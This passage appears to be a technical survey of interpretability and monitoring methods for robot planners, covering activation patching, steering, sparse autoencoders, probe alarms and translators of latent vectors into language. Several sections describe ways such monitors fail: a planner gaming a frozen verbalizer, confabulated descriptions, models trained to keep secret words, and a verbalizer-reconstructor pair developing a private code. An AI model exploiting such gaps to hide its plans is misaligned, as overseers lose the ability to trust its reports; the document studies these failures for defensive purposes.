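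Activation patching, the swapping method from the tests of whether a controller follows its vector, doesn't require a probe. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model once with the original instruction and once with an altered one. Then they repeated the altered run but replaced the activations a at one layer with those from the original run. The layer's effect is

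effect = M(altered run with original a) − M(altered run)

where M is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If the error is 0.30 with the altered instruction and 0.12 after the replacement, the effect is −0.18, so that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

They patched layers inside the controllers rather than the activations passed to the controllers. Using 10,000 moments from simulated demonstrations, they tested instructions with synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, or objects that weren't in the scene, as well as an empty instruction. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", produced some of the largest effects. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as using a synonym. These tests measure whether words influence the predicted movement, but not whether the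 robot would do what the new words meant.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions greatly affected the movement but hardly changed the overall pattern of similarities among activations. Anyone who looked only for large changes in the vectors, or grouped them by similarity, could have missed the difference between left and right.

Patching every layer separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For some layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of a reversed direction was close to zero even though the measured effect was large. An auditor would have to check the estimates on each model before relying on them.

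Grant and colleagues recorded activations in two layers of π0.5's controller during one task. They then used these to replace the controller's activations at every step of an episode with a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

They repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air or on another object there. A probe that labelled those activations "pick up the block" could have been right in every recorded scene, because the block was always in the same place, even though the activations specified the place and not the block. The probe's test data would have to include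 scenes in which the object had moved to distinguish the object from its location.

### Steering with directions that have names

Cercola and colleagues steered a plan vector directly. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead changed activations inside VLAs that output movements as tokens, so no planner's command was involved. Each layer of such a model includes a step that computes

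output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Training fixes the vectors w₁ to wₘ, and the current input sets the numbers f₁ to fₘ, which determine how strongly each vector contributes. The w vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, so researchers can check which words each one makes more likely. Häon and colleagues collected vectors that made words such as "slow", "fast" or "up" more likely, then set their f values to a fixed number while the robot was running.

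In simulation, the "fast" vectors made OpenVLA move its gripper 28% further on average than the "slow" vectors did. In tests of π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a real arm, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, whereas "high" and "fast" made little difference. Randomly chosen vectors had hardly any effect, and adding the corresponding word to the prompt had less effect than steering.

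Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated what the steered model would have done at each moment. The test therefore doesn't show how a steered robot would behave over a whole task.

This method works because the model began as a language model, so its internal vectors can still be compared with words. A subgoal vector trained only on movement error has no such vocabulary. Even in these VLAs, the names weren't entirely reliable. One group of vectors could combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning could shift between models and tasks.

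### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without labels. It expands an activation vector h into a code c in which only a few numbers are non-zero, then tries to reconstruct h from the code:

c = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vc + d

W, V, b and d are learned. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each position in the code is called a feature. Ideally, a feature is active in one recognisable kind of situation, such as closing the gripper, so that a person can name it.

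In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots still work when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. In one middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA rounds each part of a movement to one of 256 values, so small errors can result in the wrong value and leave the arm stuck. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tested.

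They then looked for features whose activity changed at turning points in the gripper's path. Suppressing single features of this type made OpenVLA fail more often. In π0.5, changing single features in the vision-language model, whose activations the controller uses, had almost no effect, while changing nearly any highly ranked feature in the controller itself made the robot fail. A feature that becomes active at every grasp therefore doesn't necessarily control grasping. The method also misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping or the robot switching to a different object.

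Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tested, which suggests that several features often carry the same information.

### A probe as an alarm

A supervisor's most practical use for a probe is to watch for something specific. A company worried about knives, for example, can train a probe for "the target is a knife", run it on every subgoal vector and pause the robot when the probability is high. This takes very little computing and no human monitoring, but it only works if the controller follows the vector, which a swap test can check.

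Such an alarm is harder to use when the event it detects is rare. Suppose one command in 500 involves a knife, and the probe catches 95% of those but gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 10,000 commands, which take about 21 minutes at 8 per second, it will catch 19 of the 20 knife commands and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real. Waiting for several alarms in a row would filter out some of the false ones but give less warning.

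The company would have to test the probe again after every retraining, because new coordinates could make the probe's old weights meaningless. Progress Probes worked on new tasks, but with the same π0.5 weights. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports near-perfect probes before and after fine-tuning, but it trained a new probe each time, so it doesn't show whether the old probe would still have worked. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that probes don't provide a common set of features for comparing models, and uses sparse autoencoders for that purpose.

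A knife probe also won't flag a plan to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified in advance, but people still have to interpret them. Grant and colleagues identified 79 concepts in their autoencoders by comparing each feature's activity in tasks that involved a concept with its activity in tasks that didn't, so someone had to think of the concept first.

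## Translating subgoal vectors into language

Unlike a probe, a translation into ordinary language could reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. But language models can produce a fluent sentence from almost any input, so a supervisor needs a way to tell a correct translation from a merely plausible one.

### Matching a listener's beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a definition of correct translation for the learned vectors that agents send each other. In one of the paper's games, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding. Neither can see the other, but each sends the other a vector of 64 numbers at every step. The cars might be exchanging exact coordinates or only signaling when they enter and leave the intersection, and nobody can tell which by looking at the numbers.

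Machine translation usually learns from sentences that people have already translated, and no such examples exist for these vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein therefore compare how messages affect a listener's beliefs. Let s be the speaker's situation, which the listener can't observe, and o what the listener observes for itself. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives the message z should believe

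p(s | z, o) = p(z | s) p(s, o) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, o)

where the sum covers every situation s′ the speaker could be in. The mismatch between a vector z and a sentence z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[ Σ p(s | z, o) ln( p(s | z, o) / p(s | z′, o) ) ]

This time the sum is over the possible situations s. The sum is 0 when both messages produce the same beliefs and grows as the beliefs diverge. E averages the sum over the contexts in which the two messages are likely to occur, so a translation can't score well by fitting only one context. The best translation of a vector is the sentence with the smallest q.

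Suppose the kitchen robot's planner has determined whether the owner wants the cup or the plate, but the controller assigns equal probability to both. The table compares one of the planner's vectors with two phrases people use when they take the planner's place.

| Message | Used when the owner wants the cup | Used when the owner wants the plate | Listener's belief in "cup" | Mismatch with the vector |
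|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector z | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
| "the small one" | 8% | 2% | 0.8 | 0.037 |
| "that one" | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.368 |

For "the small one", the belief is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8, and the mismatch is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037. People rarely use this phrase, but it is the better translation. A conventional system that picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations would choose "that one", which gives the listener no information.

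Andreas and colleagues also prove that matching beliefs limits how much reward a listener can lose by relying on a translation. If q is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, that listener earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands the vectors. For "the small one", the limit is √0.073 ≈ 0.27. The proof covers a simplified game with one message and one action, and it assumes that the listener always takes the best action given its beliefs, which isn't true of a controller that has learned to rely on its own camera.

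The test used close to 400 recorded driving games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. A listener had to work out which of two situations a speaker had been in when it sent a message. With the learned agents' vectors translated into English, a simulated human listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the most-common-phrase method and 50% for random phrases. The simulated listener scored 77% on people's own messages, and the learned agents scored 85% on each other's vectors. Most of the information that distinguished the situations was therefore lost in translation. The simulated listener only approximated real people, agreeing with them on 77% of driving judgments.

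In the other direction, translating people's messages into vectors gave a learned driver an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the most-common-phrase method. The driver completed 67% of games with either method. Two learned drivers using their own code earned 1.93 and completed 71%.

The method did better in simpler games, in which the speaker had to indicate one of two colours or one of two birds. For colours, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's colour names. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the learned agent had found a more effective way to tell colours apart and that the translation preserved it.

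The result is a dictionary, so it contains only phrases people have already used in the same game. For a kitchen robot, those phrases could come from recordings of people giving spoken commands to a controller. But if nobody said "put the bowl on the stove", the dictionary has no entry for it, and the nearest phrase may sound harmless.

### When the message is a command

A natural test for translating a report, such as "I am at the intersection", is whether the translation gives the listener the same beliefs as the original. A command also affects what the listener does, and a translation that preserves the beliefs may not preserve that effect.

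Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two languages for describing shapes. One has a name for every shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker describes a target shape, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. When the target is a large hexagon, "many" gives the most accurate belief about the shape, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator optimized only for the listener's action would therefore have to choose "few", even though it is false of a hexagon.

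They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents. A robot's supervisor may want both kinds of translation. Matching beliefs could explain why the planner issued a command, for example that it mistook a glass for plastic, while matching actions would help predict the arm's next movement. The two translations can differ greatly because a controller can learn to respond to a command in a way that doesn't fit its wording, as happened with the spearmen and swordsmen.

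The same formula works for actions if we replace beliefs about the situation with the probability of each action u:

q(action) = E[ Σ p(u | z, o) ln( p(u | z, o) / p(u | z′, o) ) ]

If a vector makes the robot take the cup in 90% of runs and the sentence "pick up the cup" does so in 80%, the mismatch is again 0.037. Measuring this requires a controller that accepts both vectors and sentences, like the one Cercola and colleagues used to compare plan vectors with language.

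This measure can fail when the controller's actions don't depend on the messages it receives. Every mismatch is then 0, so any sentence counts as a perfect translation. Matching beliefs can produce a detailed and accurate account of the planner's information even if none of that information affects the arm. With either method, the swap test has to come before the translation.

### Fast-ThinkAct

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, built a translator into the training of a robot's planner. Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move, which helps with long or unfamiliar tasks but can take several seconds per decision. Fast-ThinkAct replaces about 250 tokens of such reasoning with six vectors. Training and use involve these parts:

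1. A teacher, a vision-language model, writes five pieces of reasoning for each example. Each earns a reward, for instance for completing the goal or predicting the gripper's path accurately. The system keeps the pieces with the highest and lowest rewards.
2. The planner learns to produce six vectors, one after another, in place of the text.
3. A verbalizer, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, learns to turn the six vectors into reasoning.
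4. The planner also processes five extra inputs called spatial tokens. A small network converts the output for each one into a waypoint, a position in the camera image that the gripper should pass through.
5. The controller receives internal values that the planner stored while processing the spatial tokens, along with the robot's current state, and produces the movement.

Fast-ThinkAct takes 805 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7,513 for ThinkAct, an earlier system that reasons in text. Huang and colleagues report this as an 89.3% reduction, but part of it comes from using a planner with 3 billion parameters rather than 7 billion. Compared with a 3-billion-parameter version of ThinkAct, which takes 5,674 milliseconds, the reduction is about 86%. Fast-ThinkAct also completed 89.7% of tasks on LIBERO, compared with 83.1% for the smaller ThinkAct.

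The verbalizer starts with ordinary language training, in which it learns to predict the teacher's best reasoning τ⁺ from the vectors. After 3,000 rounds, its weights stay fixed and the planner trains for another 1,500 rounds with the loss

L(verb) = −ln σ( 0.1 × [ ln( p(τ⁺ | z) / p₀(τ⁺) ) − ln( p(τ⁻ | z) / p₀(τ⁻) ) ] )

where τ⁻ is the worst reasoning, p₀ is the probability the verbalizer gives without the vectors, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the vectors raise the log-probability of the best reasoning by 12 and that of the worst by 2. The difference is 10, so the loss is −ln σ(1) ≈ 0.31. If they raised both by 12, the loss would be −ln σ(0) ≈ 0.69. Vectors that make the verbalizer favour the good reasoning over the bad therefore reduce the loss.

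Removing this loss lowered the average score on three question-answering benchmarks from 52.8 to 48.5, and the average success rate on three robot benchmarks from 68.2% to 66.9%. The verbalizer therefore seems worth keeping for its effect on performance, though the benefit for robot control is small. By contrast, one set of planners did just as well without the CLIP term in Latent Codes as Bridges.

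### Two gaps between the text and the movement

The verbalizer is trained to match the teacher's best reasoning, so its text may not describe what the vectors will make the arm do. Suppose the teacher's best reasoning leads to the cup, but the planner has misread the scene and is about to send the arm to the knife. The loss still falls if the verbalizer's text leads to the cup, because no term compares the text with the planner's waypoints or the arm's movement. The text and the movement will often agree, since the teacher's rewards depend partly on the gripper's path and all the components are trained on the same examples. They are most likely to disagree when the planner makes a mistake, which is when a supervisor most needs the text.

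Fixing the verbalizer's weights for the last 1,500 rounds makes this more worrying. Training then adapts the vectors to the verbalizer but can't make the verbalizer describe them more accurately. The planner can improve its score by producing vectors that the verbalizer turns into good reasoning, even if its plan hasn't improved.

The text and the movement also come from different vectors. The verbalizer reads the six reasoning vectors, while the controller receives the stored keys and values of the spatial tokens. Keys and values are lists of numbers that a transformer computes for each token in each layer so that other tokens can draw on it. Because the spatial tokens come after the reasoning vectors, they can draw on the reasoning as well as directly on the image and the instruction. If they draw mostly on the image and the instruction, the supervisor would learn little about the arm even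 from a perfect translation of the reasoning. Swapping the six vectors for those of another instruction, while keeping the image and everything else fixed, would show how much the vectors affect the waypoints and the movement.

The waypoints may be more useful than the text for predicting the movement. Training compares them with the gripper's real path, and a person can draw them on the camera image to see whether they lead to the cup or the knife. However, the waypoints come from the planner's final output, while the controller receives stored values from the planner's earlier layers. Using the earlier layers gave better results on LIBERO (89.7%) than using the later layers (88.3%) or the final output (87.1%).

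Huang and colleagues show two examples of the verbalized text beside the teacher's reasoning. One question is whether a robot in a video has picked up a glass. The verbalized text gives the correct answer, that it has, and is shorter than the teacher's reasoning. The other question is whether a room is on the ground floor. The teacher's reasoning reaches the wrong answer, that it is, while the verbalized text mentions the view from the window and gives the answer that it isn't. Both examples are about answering questions, so neither shows whether the text would match a movement the robot was about to make.

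Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the robot runs without the verbalizer. But this also means that a wrong translation has no visible consequences, so a supervisor could read many of them before noticing.

Running the verbalizer also takes time, so a robot that had to wait for a translation before every movement would lose some of the speed the vectors were meant to provide. A company could instead translate the vectors while the robot keeps moving, or translate only those from the minutes before an incident.

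### PLaT, a planner trained with its own text decoder

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, connect vectors and text more closely in PLaT, a language model that solves maths problems. Its planner computes a series of vectors, each from the question and the earlier vectors. A separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of the solution. Training minimises

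L = −Σ ln P(next token | current vector, earlier tokens in the same piece)

over all the pieces of the correct solution, and the error flows through the decoder into the planner. In the main version, the decoder can't see the question or the pieces it has already produced. Any specific number in the text must therefore come from the vector or be a guess, whereas a decoder that could read the question might work out a plausible step by itself.

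PLaT's decoder also produces the final answer, so the text a supervisor reads and the answer both come from the same series of vectors, unlike Fast-ThinkAct's text and movements. A comparable robot would send its controller the same vector that the text decoder reads. Even then, the text might not describe how the planner reached its decision. PLaT never feeds decoded text back into the planner, so a wrong intermediate step can appear in the text without affecting the answer.

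One vector can have several readings. Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled ten readings at each step of solving 1,319 school maths problems. On average, the ten included 4.6 different texts, and another language model judged 4.3 of these compatible with the reference solution. Any difference in wording counts as a different reading, so many may mean the same thing. But in one example, the most probable reading gave the answer −10, while a random sample from the same vector gave the correct answer, 10. If a robot's vector could be read as both "left" and "right", a single translation would not show a supervisor the ambiguity, but sampling several would.

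PLaT was also less accurate than written reasoning. With a language model of one billion parameters, its first sampled answer was right 36.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the same model trained to write out its steps. With a smaller model, PLaT took 32% less time than written reasoning, but it did so by skipping most of the intermediate text. Wang, Peng and colleagues tested PLaT only on maths, and they say its usefulness for auditing is unverified, since a fluent translation of the vectors can be wrong or can fail to describe the computation behind the answer.

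### Asking questions about activations

Fast-ThinkAct and PLaT train the planner and the translator together, but researchers have also built translators for existing language models. In LatentQA (2024), a language model learns to answer questions about activations. Early versions specialised in particular kinds of questions, such as those about a model's hidden instructions or its beliefs about the user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a single model to answer any question about another model's activations, including those of fine-tuned models that were not used in training.

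According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the point the activations came from. For a robot, such an oracle could replace a collection of probes. A supervisor could ask "Is the target sharp?" and then "Is anyone's hand in the way?" without collecting new labels for each question.

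A correct answer may still reveal little about the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. On a robot, the oracle might recover the instruction "clear the table" from the vector and guess "cup" because robots usually start with cups. This is a serious concern for planners like the one Cui and colleagues studied, whose vectors mostly repeated the instruction. A fair test would compare the oracle with a language model that receives only the instruction and the camera image.

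Oracles also tend to answer when they have little basis for an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that an oracle often does so "even when confidence is low", and notes that the answer's wording doesn't indicate the uncertainty. In the paper's tests, the confidence an oracle stated when asked gave almost no information about whether its answer was right. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree reduces errors. For a knife alarm, the robot could stop whenever the answers disagree.

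### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, but nobody knows everything a vector contains. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a method that doesn't need known answers. If a description captures what is in an activation, it should be possible to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, so researchers can score the description by how accurate the reconstruction is.

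*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a system, built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding in its prompt and generates a short description. The second copy, the reconstructor, turns that description back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because the verbalizer outputs nonsense without this step.

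The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The initial summaries reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

A high FVE is compatible with losing the detail that matters most. Suppose a robot has four commands:

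| Command | Vector |
|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | (5, 1) |
| Pick up the knife | (5, −1) |
| Put down the cup | (−5, 1) |
| Put down the knife | (−5, −1) |

If a verbalizer produces only "pick something up" or "put something down", the reconstructor can output (5, 0) or (−5, 0), with a squared error of 1 for every command. Each command is at a squared distance of 26 from the average vector, (0, 0). The FVE is therefore 1 − 1/26 ≈ 0.96, even though the descriptions never distinguish the cup from the knife.

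*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training compares each reconstruction with a single target activation, so a description gets no extra reward for ruling out alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the score compares vectors rather than claims, so even a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true.

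Some descriptions contain false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. They find that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme is often enough for someone investigating a language model, but it can be too broad for a robot, since "picking up a piece of cutlery" covers both a spoon and a knife. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A robot's planner may send only one vector at a time, but a supervisor could look for claims that recur in the descriptions of successive commands.

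In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing the training signal. Their reconstructor predicts the range of activations that fit a description, rather than a single activation. On three families of language model, this kept the benefits of reconstruction training while slowing the growth of confabulation and badly written text.

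The choice of layer also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to keep a secret word. For several of them, the autoencoder revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on these models. Robots differ in which layers they pass to the controller, so a translator should read at least those layers. It should report information from other layers separately, because the controller may never receive it.

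Retraining the robot wouldn't always require training a new autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss in FVE. This isn't evidence that it would work on a model retrained from a new random initialization.

### Use in monitoring language models

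Despite these errors, the descriptions have helped find problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They could check the data directly, without having to trust the description. In a separate test, automated auditors with access to an autoencoder were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

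Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring activations because a model's written reasoning may become less informative as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. A robot company that monitored its planner by turning activations into text would still need limits on force and speed, because the descriptions can be wrong.

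Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders were designed for language models, and the results above come from language models' activations, not from a robot's command vector. Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer translates a robot planner's vectors into text, but not the vectors that the robot's controller receives.

Adapting an autoencoder to a robot looks feasible when the planner is a vision-language model, since engineers could copy the planner to make the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Figure's recordings for Helix already have instructions attached to each segment, and these could replace the initial summaries. Helix 2.5 would be harder because it began with random weights, so it may have no language model to copy.

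### Testing a translation

A translation should help someone predict what the robot will do in scenes the translator wasn't trained on. Researchers could adapt the prediction test suggested for decoded pictures by showing some viewers the translation and others a translation from a different moment. If people are right 70% of the time from the image and instruction alone, a translation that raises this to 72% is nearly useless, even if it reads well. The scenes should include unusual targets and objects in new places. The translation "pick up the block" would lead people to wrong predictions about the controllers Grant and colleagues studied, whose arms went to where the block used to be.

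The translation should also change when the vector changes. Swapping the cup vector for the plate vector while keeping the image fixed should change the translation from "cup" to "plate". If it doesn't, the translator may be describing the scene rather than the vector. Researchers should also make small random changes to the vector that don't affect the robot's movement. If those turn "cup" into "knife", the translator is too unstable to use as an alarm. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* runs a related test on language models, using word analogies to check whether changes in the descriptions match changes in the vectors.

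Another way to check the translation is to reverse it. A reconstructor turns the sentence back into a vector, and the controller acts on that vector instead of the original, first in simulation. The test is whether the robot still fetches the cup, because numerical closeness between the two vectors can be misleading. Jin and colleagues' nearly perfect reconstruction made OpenVLA fail every task.

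Editing the sentence before translating it back is more demanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then reconstructed a vector from the original description and one from the edited description, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation:

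h(new) = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original, and α sets the strength of the edit. When α was large enough, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or a related word such as "house" about half the time. The equivalent test for a robot would change "cup" to "plate" in the description and count how often the arm fetches the plate. A success rate of 50% would be good evidence that the description refers to something the robot uses, but it would be far too low for correcting a robot holding a knife.

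A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could pass even these tests with a private code. The reconstruction objective doesn't require words to have their ordinary meanings, so "the red cup" could come to stand for a fast movement to the left, and the reconstructor would still decode it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable through the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from it. Researchers can check that this works by having someone paraphrase each description before it goes to the reconstructor. If the paraphrase no longer produces the same behaviour, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader would have missed.
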